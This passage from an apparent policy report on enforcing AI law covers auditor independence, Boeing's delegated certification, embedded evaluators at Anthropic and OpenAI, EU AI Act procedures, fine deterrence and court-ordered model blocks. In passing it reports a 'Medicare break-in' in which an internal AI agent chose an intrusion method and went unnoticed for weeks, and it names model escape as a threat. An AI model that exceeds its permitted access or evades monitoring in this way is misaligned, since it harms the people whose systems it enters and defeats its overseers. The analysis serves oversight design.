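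For AI, *q* is probably low. Engineers largely agree on how to measure particulates, but Farthing and colleagues wrote in 2024 that there was no single accepted way to audit AI. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, was less than a year old, and people were still working out what complying with it meant. Farthing and colleagues added that no industry in Australia had mature AI auditing.

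Two honest auditors could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the credit-scoring tool if one compared error rates by turnover and the other did not. An auditor who had deliberately avoided that comparison could defend the omission as professional judgement.

The regulator has to specify the tests before it can judge the auditors. For credit scoring, it could require separate error rates for small and large firms, a minimum sample of each, and an explanation of any gap above a set size. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, says repeatable tests also matter for the most capable models.

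Random assignment also requires enough qualified auditors. The European Commission already faces a shortage of them when it appoints experts to evaluate models. If only three firms can audit a frontier model and two are excluded because they have worked for its developer, the regulator has to appoint the third.

### Delegated checking at Boeing

A regulator can also authorise a company's own employees to check its products. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long done this because it has too few engineers to examine every part of a new aircraft. Boeing paid and managed the employees who approved its designs on the FAA's behalf.

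The arrangement failed with the Boeing 737 MAX. The aircraft's new MCAS software could push its nose down automatically based on a single sensor. During development, Boeing increased how far the software could move the horizontal stabiliser at a time, from 0.6 degrees to 2.5. Key FAA officials did not know about the change, and the FAA left much of the safety assessment to Boeing. The FAA also agreed to Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Faulty sensor readings then triggered the software on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

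A committee of the US House of Representatives later published the results of a 2016 Boeing survey, in which 39% of the responding employees who did checks for the FAA reported perceiving undue pressure. The FAA also knew too little about MCAS to recognise that it should examine the software itself.

In 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve these employees individually and give them advisers at the agency whom they could contact directly. Congress also introduced penalties for managers who interfere with the employees' work. Manufacturers must disclose more about safety-critical systems, and the FAA must review certain novel features before delegating any checks on them. The FAA had already stopped letting Boeing issue the final safety certificate for each new 737 MAX, and it returned part of that job only in 2025.

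These changes helped but did not remove the conflict of interest. In 2024, an expert panel ordered by Congress found that Boeing managers still had opportunities to retaliate. An AI law that let a developer's safety team certify the developer's models would create the same conflict, in a field where almost every important feature is novel.

### Examiners who work inside the company

Banking and nuclear regulators put their own staff inside the companies they oversee. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has had resident inspectors at power plants since the late 1970s, usually at least two per site. It normally moves them within seven years so that they do not become too close to the operator. The operator must give them office space and the same access as regular employees, and may not warn staff that an inspector is coming. The largest US banks also host teams from the Office of the Comptroller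 of the Currency, which supervises national banks.

Resident examiners see ordinary work as well as the documents a company prepares for an inspection. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, makes a similar case for AI in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). It argues that tests just before release miss dangers that arise during training or when a company uses a model internally, and reveal little about a company's procedures, such as whether it monitors all its agents. Both problems appeared in the Medicare break-in, when an internal agent's activity went unnoticed for weeks.

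Examiners who work on site can still miss a great deal. About 65 bank examiners were working at JPMorgan Chase in 2012 when its London traders lost more than $6 billion. A Senate inquiry found that the bank had withheld information from the examiners, and that the regulator had not followed up on reports it received of traders repeatedly exceeding their risk limits.

### Anthropic's arrangement with METR

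In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" and cited bank supervision as a precedent. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess models during training.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had begun to receive this access. EconoTimes reported that six METR employees got company equipment and workspace. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions but can require redactions.

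The first report under close access, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR's staff, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, worked at the company for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They took no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models.

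Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers go faster, which is a reasonable concern. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, disclose the redactions and describe what kinds of evidence were missing, but readers still have to take the conclusions largely on trust.

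The access did reveal something outsiders could not have found. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that METR read the confidential version, which gave a central estimate just below two and described a figure above two as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

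In September, soon after Amodei's pledge, SE Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with such ties might have to decline the audit. SE Gyges also objected that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

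The objection about authority is the strongest, because more staff and stricter conflict-of-interest rules would not resolve it. METR said in an earlier statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, that it did not intend to claim that it was "providing meaningful oversight or accountability".

### OpenAI's arrangements with four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access" in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has a limited task. METR, for example, will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.

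Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, published unusually detailed terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff get six weeks with a handful of models, selected internal tests and many records of past runs, access that Transluce wrote is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on any requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which is a serious limit after the Medicare and Hugging Face break-ins, but OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, a board committee of the OpenAI Foundation, will receive the full findings.

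Six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that they cannot publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. OpenAI cannot redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

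Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz compared this to contract work.

| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Redacting | Anthropic could redact any non-public information in the first report | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information |
| Delaying | Anthropic has no veto; the first report came out a week after the work ended | OpenAI can ask for a delay, for example to fix a problem first |
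| Ending access | Anthropic, since it gave the access voluntarily | OpenAI; Transluce's access runs for six weeks and Apollo's for four months |

In September, OpenAI listed time to fix problems among its principles for outside assessors, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Delaying the report briefly makes sense if it describes a security hole that criminals could use, but less sense if it finds that the company broke its own safety rules.

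Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. That requirement would probably deter an employee who wanted to report a problem quietly. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

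### What a statute would need to add

The voluntary arrangements have shown that outsiders can work inside a frontier developer and publish conclusions the company might not have chosen. The companies still control the parts that matter most in a dispute. A law that turned these evaluators into something like bank examiners would need to change at least five things:

1. **Access.** The examiners would have a legal right to enter, stay and see whatever the company's own researchers can see, including internal models and messages. The company could not narrow or end that access.
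2. **Appointment and pay.** The regulator would choose the examiners, pay them from a levy on developers, rotate them and restrict moves to the companies they had examined.
3. **Reporting.** The regulator would receive every finding unredacted. The company could ask it to remove secrets from the public version or delay publication, but the regulator would decide, by a fixed deadline.
4. **Interviews.** Any employee could speak to an examiner privately, with protection from retaliation.
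5. **Consequences.** The regulator would have to respond to serious findings in writing and could order the company to act on them.

Government examiners might know less about frontier models than METR's staff. The regulator could hire METR or a similar group to do the technical work, as long as the group answered to the regulator, not the developer. The examiners would also have to follow strict security rules, as the Commission's outside experts do.

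Australia will soon have to decide how much of this to require. One of its six planned duties for frontier companies is to permit independent evaluations. If the bill requires no more than that, a company could choose its own evaluator, approve the staff, redact the evidence and still comply. Australia would also struggle to station examiners in California, where both companies have their headquarters. But it could require that its regulator receive the full reports of evaluators already working there, as a condition of access to the Australian market.

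## Choosing a response and setting the penalty

Once a regulator has proof of a breach, it has to choose a response, and the best-known one, a fine, is often not the most useful. Ordering the software company to test the credit-scoring tool would reveal how it treats small firms, which a €1 million fine would not.

### From advice to prosecution

Most regulators can choose responses ranging from a friendly letter to a referral for criminal trial. The table applies eight of them to the scoring tool, assuming that the guardrail law provides them all.

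| Response | What the regulator does | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Explains how to test the tool on small firms | The company misunderstood an unclear duty |
| Warning | Records the breach in writing and sets out the consequences of repeating it | A first, minor breach |
| Binding commitment | Accepts the company's promise to run the test by a set date, and can enforce it | The company admits the problem and offers a good remedy |
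| Order to correct | Requires the test, and a repair if the tool fails | The company disputes the problem or delays |
| Interim measure | Stops banks from using the tool on small firms until it decides the case | Serious harm would continue during the investigation |
| Fine | Makes the company pay for the breach | The company was careless or saved money by skipping the test |
| Withdrawal from the market | Bans sales and makes banks stop using the tool | No repair works, or the company ignores orders |
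| Prosecution | Refers the company or its managers to prosecutors | Someone lied to investigators or defied an order |

The responses are only roughly in order of severity. An interim measure depends on urgency rather than blame, so a company that cooperates fully may still have to suspend its tool for a few weeks. Regulators can also combine responses. Here, ordering the test would protect future borrowers, and a fine would take back what the company saved by skipping it.

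A binding commitment is often the quickest way to fix a problem, because the company designs the remedy itself and has little reason to appeal. But the regulator normally closes the case without finding a breach, and the company may offer the cheapest promise it thinks officials will accept. A promise to "improve testing" is almost worthless because it is too vague for a regulator to check, unlike a promise to test the tool on at least 400 small firms by June and to stop scoring them if it wrongly refuses more than 8%.

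### Responsive regulation

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed that a regulator should normally start with persuasion, move to harsher measures if the company does not fix the problem, and ease off once it does. They drew the measures as a pyramid, with persuasion at the base, where most cases should end, and the loss of a licence at the tip.

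Some companies break a rule because they misunderstand it or make a mistake, while others calculate that breaking it is cheaper than complying. At first, a regulator usually cannot tell which kind of company it is dealing with. Punishing every company antagonises those that would have cooperated and means paying for unnecessary court cases, but the calculating companies ignore a regulator that only persuades. Starting gently and then escalating lets the regulator learn from how each company responds.

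Persuasion works in this scheme because the company knows something worse may follow. The intermediate steps also matter, because a regulator that can only write letters or ban a product will rarely ban one over a missing test, and companies will count on that.

Critics object that regulators tend to start with persuasion and stay there. Kenneth Hayne's royal commission found roughly this problem at ASIC and recommended that the regulator begin by asking whether a court should decide the consequences of a breach. Vibeke Lehmann Nielsen and Christine Parker, in *Testing Responsive Regulation in Regulatory Enforcement* (2009), studied Australia's competition regulator and found limited evidence that it escalated as the theory describes.

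AI makes it riskier for a regulator to respond mildly at first. Responsive regulation works best when the regulator and the company deal with each other repeatedly and the first breach does limited damage. Neither condition holds if a developer publishes the weights of a dangerous model, because nobody can recall the copies.

Braithwaite replies that starting with persuasion is a presumption, which a regulator can override when the danger is grave. That covers the case of a dangerous model but does less about regulators that never escalate. An enforcement scheme has to work with the officials it will have, even if those who never escalate are arguably failing to apply the theory. Legislators can help by setting a deadline for each step and requiring the regulator to publish its reasons if it does not take the next one.

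For the scoring tool, a letter with a short deadline would be a sensible first response. If the company had hidden the missing test from its customers, the regulator should skip the letter.

### How the EU escalates against an AI system

Article 79 of the AI Act contains a sequence with deadlines for AI systems under national authorities:

1. The authority evaluates a system if it has sufficient reason to think that the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights.
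2. If it finds a breach, it orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system. The company has 15 working days at most, and other product law may allow less.
3. If the company does not do enough, the authority restricts or bans the system in its own country and notifies the Commission and the other member states.
4. The other authorities have three months to object, or 30 days if the case concerns a practice that the Act prohibits. If nobody objects, the measure stands and the other states must take similar steps. If someone does, the Commission has six months from the notification to decide, or 60 days for a prohibited practice.

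Before issuing the order in step 2, the authority normally gives the company at least ten working days to respond, though it can skip this in an emergency. A company ordered to act on the scoring tool could probably not retrain and retest it in 15 working days. But it could stop scoring small firms in that time, which would protect them while it repaired the tool.

Article 82 lets an authority demand action when a high-risk system complies with the Act but still presents a risk. If an unexpected fault appeared in a properly tested scoring tool, the authority could require a repair but could not impose a fine, because there would be no breach.

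### How the EU escalates against a general-purpose model

For general-purpose models, Article 93 lets the Commission request that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a serious systemic risk that an evaluation has revealed, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine a developer that does not comply with such a request.

The Commission may hold a structured dialogue first. If the developer of a model with systemic risk offers commitments during it, the Commission can make them binding and end the matter. This is close to Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid, except that the Commission does not have to start with the mildest response.

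The implementing regulation on model evaluations, in force since 10 August 2026, also governs how the European Commission gets from a suspected breach to a fine. The Commission opens proceedings, sends the developer its preliminary findings, gives it access to the evidence, considers its reply and then decides whether to impose a fine. If the Commission finds no grounds for one, it closes the case. It can reopen the case if the developer breaks its commitments, if the developer gave misleading information, or if the systemic risk changes significantly.

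Before opening proceedings, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market. The case must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act covers. The Commission must also make a prima facie finding of a breach, meaning that the evidence appears to show one on a first assessment. This standard is deliberately lower than proof because waiting for proof would delay the order too long. The regulation sets no maximum duration for such an order. A developer could argue that a court should not accept an open-ended ban based on provisional evidence, and that the original AI Act never mentions interim measures for models. Nobody has tested either argument yet.

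The safeguards for developers cost different amounts of time.

| Safeguard | Cost in time | What it protects |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary findings before a fine | However long officials need to write out the case | The developer learns exactly what it has to answer |
| Written reply | At least 21 days, and longer if the Commission grants an extension | The developer can correct mistakes before they become a decision |
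| Access to the file, after the preliminary findings | Probably weeks, since others may dispute what the Commission discloses | The developer can find evidence in its favour that officials overlooked |
| Five years to impose a fine | None; it puts pressure on the Commission | The developer does not have to defend decisions after staff have left and records are gone |
| Five years to collect a fine | None | The developer is not liable indefinitely |

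The main reply can be up to 50 pages long, not counting annexes of evidence, and the Commission can ignore anything that arrives late. For a continuing breach, the first five-year period starts only when the breach ends. It restarts after an information request, a request for access to a model, an invitation to a dialogue or the opening of proceedings, up to a total of ten years plus any time the case spends in court.

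A three-week reply period is a short delay, and worth it to avoid a wrong decision. When EU cases take years, as the privacy complaints against Meta did, the reply period accounts for very little of the delay. The regulation sets deadlines for developers but none for the Commission to finish a case, so a slow investigation could still comply with every rule in it.

Articles 75c and 75d, which the omnibus added to the Act, require similar procedural rules for the AI systems that the AI Office supervises. The Commission was consulting on a draft of these rules in late 2026. In the Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings*, published on 19 November, Risto Uuk and Eliška Andrš broadly supported the draft's provisions on access to the file and limitation periods. They asked for equal treatment on time limits and better protection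 for third parties that give the Commission information. This protection matters a lot for gathering evidence, because a bank that depends on its AI supplier will stay silent if the supplier can easily identify it from the file.

### How large a fine has to be

A fine deters a company only if breaking the law costs more than it saves. The economist Gary Becker set out the basic calculation in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). Let *g* be what the company saves by not complying, *F* the fine, and *p* the probability that the regulator catches and fines it. If the company ignores its duty, it gains *g* and can expect to lose *p* × *F*. It therefore gains from complying only if

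*p* × *F* > *g*

Suppose that proper testing would cost a company €2 million and that 5% of companies that skip it end up with a fine. The fine must then exceed

€2 million ÷ 0.05 = €40 million

If the regulator also makes the company carry out the missing test, the company loses its saving when it is caught, and a fine of just over €38 million is enough.

A company with an annual turnover of €500 million cannot receive a fine that large for breaching its main duties under the AI Act. Three per cent of its turnover is €15 million, which is also the fixed maximum. With a 5% chance of a fine, the most it can expect to lose is €750,000, well under half of what it saves. For a €15 million fine to deter it, *p* must exceed

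€2 million ÷ €15 million ≈ 13%

The same calculation gives very different answers for other companies. All the savings below are invented.

| Company | Maximum fine | Saving from the breach | Probability of a fine needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small software company, €20 million turnover | €0.6 million | €0.1 million | 17% |
| Medium-sized company, €500 million turnover | €15 million | €2 million | 13% |
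| Frontier developer, €20 billion turnover, skips a €2 million test | €600 million | €2 million | 0.3% |
| The same developer, releases a model a month early | €600 million | €100 million | 17% |

The small company's maximum fine is low because Article 99 caps fines for small and medium-sized firms at the lower of the fixed sum and the percentage. The frontier developer has almost no reason to skip a cheap test but a strong reason to skip one that would delay a profitable release. A regulator should therefore worry more about how long a safety measure delays a product than about how much it costs.

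These are also the maximum fines, and regulators usually impose much less. Delay weakens them further. If the medium-sized company pays its €15 million four and a half years after the breach, and could have earned 10% a year on the money in the meantime, the fine costs it the equivalent of only about €9.8 million at the time of the breach. The probability needed then rises from 13% to about 20%.

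Some laws link the fine to the gain. One of the maximums in Australian consumer law is three times the benefit from the breach. By the same formula, a fine of that size deters only if *p* is above one third. A regulator that rarely catches anyone needs much larger fines or better ways of finding breaches, such as registers and random inspections.

The formula assumes that someone at the company did the calculation. A penalty set this way won't deter a developer that never thought about small firms, because that developer doesn't know it is saving anything. Clear advice is a better response to such a breach, so Ayres and Braithwaite's gentle first step can be worthwhile even when fines are high.

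### What else deters companies

Losing a market can cost far more than a fine. If the medium-sized company has €200 million in annual EU revenue and a 30% profit margin, a six-month ban costs it €30 million in profit. The maximum fine brings the total loss to €45 million. A 5% chance of losing that much is an expected loss of €2.25 million, so skipping the €2 million test no longer pays.

Reputation works in a similar way. Banks may stop buying from a supplier after a regulator finds that it hid a missing test, and their own supervisors may ask why they bought from it. But customers have to learn about the breach, so a regulator that keeps its decisions secret gives up much of this effect. Customers also need another supplier to switch to. It is easier for a bank to replace a scoring tool than for a company to replace the developer's model on which it has built its whole product.

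Both losses still fall mainly on shareholders, while the manager who skipped the test may have collected a bonus and left. Holding managers personally liable addresses this. Since 2016, Britain's financial regulators have required banks to make named senior managers responsible for particular areas, and can fine or ban a manager who did not take reasonable steps to prevent a breach. An AI law could require a developer to name the person who approves each release, so that those involved can't all say the decision belonged to another team.

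Prison is the harshest form of personal liability and suits few guardrail breaches. Prosecutors generally have to prove the case beyond reasonable doubt and, for serious offences, show that someone acted intentionally or recklessly. In the Medicare break-in, an AI agent chose the method while researching medical spending, so prosecutors would struggle to show that any employee intended the intrusion. It is much easier to prove that a manager defied an order, because the manager has received a document forbidding the conduct.

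### Too much deterrence

If fines are high and the duty is vague, companies will protect themselves in ways that help nobody. A bank might abandon a scoring tool that is more accurate than its loan officers. A developer might produce thousands of pages of records to impress a regulator, or stop looking for faults that it would have to report. Small companies that can't afford the lawyers may leave the market to large ones that can.

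Article 101 also sets the same maximum fine for every breach, so a developer that has already committed a serious breach risks little more by lying about it. Raising a fine beyond the amount that would bankrupt a small firm does not deter the firm any further, because a company cannot pay more than it has.

Becker's approach is to base the fine on the expected harm divided by *p*. A company would then spend money on safety whenever this cost less than the harm it prevented. This works reasonably well for a faulty product that causes €3 million of losses a year. It is little help for a missing test that has not yet hurt anyone, or for a small chance of a catastrophe whose cost would exceed any company's assets. In those cases, an order to stop is better than a fine.

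Article 99 lists factors that help authorities avoid excessive fines, including the harm, the number of people affected, the company's size, any financial gain, whether the company acted deliberately, and how far it cooperated. According to the Council of the EU, the Commission's omnibus proposal would extend the special treatment of small firms to "small mid-caps", which are slightly larger.

### Comparing penalties

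The EU mostly ties its maximum fines to turnover, whereas US legislators have generally proposed daily fines. Democratic senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act on 24 September 2026. It would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce and allow fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*).

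An earlier bill by Warner would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to a frontier model at least 21 days before release. According to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*, a company that did not comply would pay at least $100,000 a day while the model remained available. A 2025 bill from Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, would put testing under the Department of Energy and set fines of at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*.

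Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the US House of Representatives in July. It would let courts fine frontier developers up to $1 million per violation per day for breaches such as failing to report a critical safety incident. None of these bills has become law.

| Law or bill | Fine | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 99 (AI systems) | Up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for prohibited practices; €15 million or 3% for most other breaches; €7.5 million or 1% for misleading answers | In force, but most high-risk duties start in December 2027 or later |
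| AI Act, Article 101 (general-purpose models) | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Up to 30 million won, about $20,000 | In force since January 2026, with a grace period for fines |
| Schatz-Warner bill | Up to $250,000 per violation per day | Introduced in September 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Up to $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for defying an emergency order | Introduced in July 2026 |
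| Warner's earlier bill | At least $100,000 per day | Introduced in July 2026 |
| Hawley's bill | At least $1 million per day | Introduced in September 2025 |

South Korea's fine would not deter any company that saves more than $20,000 by breaking the law, even if the regulator caught every breach. The same low maximum applies to a company that ignores an order to correct its conduct. When the act took effect, the government promised not to impose fines for at least a year, so that companies could learn the rules. A grace period makes sense for new duties, particularly if officials use it to give advice, but a company that expects a tiny fine afterwards has little reason to spend it preparing. The law may still work better on large Korean companies, which care about their standing with the government, than on foreign developers.

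Daily fines and turnover-based fines suit different companies. For a frontier developer with revenue of $20 billion, a fine of 3% of turnover is $600 million. A daily fine for a single violation would take 600 days to reach that amount at $1 million a day, and more than six years at $250,000 a day. For a company with revenue of $100 million, 60 days at $250,000 a day would cost $15 million, or 15% of revenue. Daily fines are therefore harsher on small companies, though they give any company a reason to end a breach quickly.

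Fines charged per day or per violation also leave room for dispute. The regulator has to establish when the breach began, and a missing test could count as one violation or as one for each of a dozen customers, which would multiply the fine by 12. A law could combine daily and revenue-based fines by setting a daily fine that rises with revenue. In June, Anthropic proposed a partly similar scheme, in which fines depend on worldwide revenue and increase with repeated violations, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*.

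Australia has not published the maximum fine its planned frontier regulator could impose. The rapid review led by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) called for regulation to create incentives for safety as strong as the commercial incentives for speed, "backed by meaningful consequences". A fixed maximum in the low millions would not meet that aim for a company that can earn more by releasing a model a day earlier.

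### Whether a court should have to approve a block

Fines come too late if a model could help someone build a biological weapon next week, so a government needs the power to stop the model. US proposals differ most on who would decide to stop it.

Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that senators were negotiating a bill in September that would let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that the Commerce Secretary could also demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm.

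Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for "the legal authority to block or deter dangerous deployments". Anthropic then circulated a draft bill to a few congressional offices, and Politico published it on 16 October. Under that draft, the Department of Commerce would have to petition a federal court and prove its case before blocking a model. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the danger would have to be foreseeable and imminent, involve more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, and come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

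The FRONTIER Act has the same thresholds for damage and casualties and also requires an imminent risk. The two differ mainly in who decides and how closely a judge examines the decision.

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who orders the block | The Commerce Secretary | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request |
| When a court considers the evidence | After the Secretary issues a final order | Before any block |
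| How closely it examines the case | It can overturn the order only if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful | It decides every question itself, without deferring to the department |
| Harm that the block would cause | The Secretary has no express duty to weigh it | The court must consider it |

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary view of the evidence. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, unless the danger was too imminent. The developer would have ten days to request a hearing within the department, and the Secretary would have to rule within 30 days of the request. The provisional order would lapse after 45 days at most. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it with a new finding. The order could cover development and use inside the company as well as public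 release. Anyone who wilfully violated it could go to prison for up to ten years.

The developer could not challenge a provisional order in court except on constitutional grounds, so a Secretary acting on weak evidence could stop a company's main product for over six weeks before a judge looked at the facts. A government could abuse this power by using it against a company that had criticised it, or to help a competitor. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, disliked the draft but attributed it to a company that had been targeted by "a capricious executive branch". A judge is harder to pressure than an official the president can dismiss. The government would also have to write down its evidence to convince a judge before interrupting a service that thousands of businesses may rely on.

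One argument against requiring a court order is that it could take too long. Officials would have to prepare a full petition while the danger continued, and the developer would hold most of the evidence. Federal judges can issue temporary orders within days or even hours, but they would find it hard to judge a technical dispute about a new model that quickly. They may hesitate to act if they have to decide without deferring to any expert body.

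Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, also objected that the draft was one-sided. Hashim reported that it would require the court to weigh the harm from blocking a model but not the harm from leaving it available. Calvin thought the draft might make it harder to restrict a model than it is under existing law, because it would also stop state courts and legislatures from suspending one over catastrophic risks.

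Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, responded that the draft did not contain everything the company would like to see in law, according to *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He promised to rewrite the part that overrides state laws, but that would not change the need for a court order.

American law already uses both approaches. The Consumer Product Safety Commission generally has to go to a federal court for an urgent order against a hazardous product. The Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft without a court order, and it grounded the Boeing 737 MAX three days after the second crash. China, the EU and many other countries had already acted by then, so having the power to move quickly did not ensure that the agency used it.

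How much a delay matters depends on the strength of the evidence. Suppose a court needs 14 days, and a real danger has a 5% chance of causing $1 billion in damage in that time. Blocking the model costs its developer and users $2 million a day. If officials think there is a 10% chance that the danger is real, waiting has an expected cost of

0.10 × 0.05 × $1 billion = $5 million

while an immediate block has a 90% chance of being a mistake, at an expected cost of

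0.90 × 14 × $2 million = $25.2 million

Waiting is better on these figures. If the chance that the danger is real rises to 50%, the cost of waiting becomes $25 million and the cost of blocking falls to $14 million. The numbers are invented and leave out deaths, which would strengthen the case for blocking sooner, and political abuse, which would strengthen the case for waiting.

Requiring a court order in every case is a mistake when the evidence is strong, and a 45-day block without one is too long when the evidence is weak. The government could instead be allowed to block a model immediately on written evidence, with the order expiring after 14 days unless a court extends it. The court should consider the harm on both sides and hear from technical experts who do not work for the developer. EU law is already fairly close to this, since the Commission can order an interim measure itself and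 the developer can immediately ask the EU's General Court to suspend it. However, the EU leaves it to the developer to bring the case, and it would be fairer to make the government bring it when an order could shut down a company's main product.

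## Staffing, funding and judging the regulator

A regulator can use these powers only if it has people who can read a test report, question an engineer and defend a decision in court. Most AI regulators are still trying to hire such people, and they compete for them with the companies they supervise.

### Skills and equipment

Investigating the credit-scoring tool would take at least five kinds of specialist.

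| Specialist | Work on the scoring tool |
|---|---|
| Engineer | Gets the right version of the tool running and checks the software company's data and logs |
| Evaluator | Designs the test on small firms and calculates the error rates |
| Investigator | Finds out from documents and interviews who decided to skip the test |
| Lawyer | Makes sure each request and order is lawful, and defends it in court |
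| Sector specialist | Judges what error rate a prudent lender would accept |

One person can sometimes fill two of these roles, but few evaluators know banking. Existing sector regulators have an advantage here. In written evidence to the German parliament, Kilian (2026) noted that BaFin, the country's financial supervisor, already has experience checking the AI components of banks' credit-risk models. It would still have to adapt its methods to the AI Act.

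A general AI regulator will have to hire outside experts for some of this knowledge. The Bundesregierung's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), the bill that applies the AI Act in Germany, budgeted for such experts because officials often know AI broadly but lack depth in particular areas. The government expected to need fewer of them as its own staff learned.

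A regulator's running costs can be as high as its staff costs. The German government planned to spend about €6.2 million a year on staff and their overheads at the Federal Network Agency, its main AI regulator. It set aside another €6.3 million for running costs such as IT, outside expertise and a "regulatory sandbox", where companies develop AI under official guidance. The agency also needs test software and a secure digital registry for confidential files.

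Testing frontier models also takes a lot of computing power. The UK's AI Security Institute warned in July 2026 that cheap tests may understate what a model can do, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive" (MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026). A regulator that can afford only short tests might therefore clear a model that a well-funded criminal could use for an attack. The institute has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing facilities. Few national regulators could match that, so smaller countries would do better to share facilities or require developers to supply the computing power for official tests.

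### How many people they have

The best-funded body in the table below has no power to penalise anyone.

| Body | Staff | Budget | Can it fine companies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | 145 in July 2026, with 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety | About €46.5 million, on a 2025 estimate | Yes |
| Germany's Federal Network Agency | 43 planned posts for the AI Act | €13.5 million a year | Yes |
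| BaFin, for AI in finance | Work equal to about 20 posts | €2.1 million a year | Yes |
| UK AI Security Institute | About 250 in August 2025; more than 100 technical staff by 2026 | £66 million a year | No |
| Australia's AI Safety Institute | Still recruiting in early 2026 | A$29.9 million over four years | No |

The AI Office figures come from a Commission official quoted by Soares (2026) in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Other counts differ slightly. Stan put the unit that evaluates models at 36 people that same week, while Henna Virkkunen had earlier told the European Parliament that it had more than 40, most with technical backgrounds, as Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* gave a combined figure of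 71 for the safety and compliance units. People join and leave, so about 70 is a fair estimate of the staff most directly involved in enforcement.

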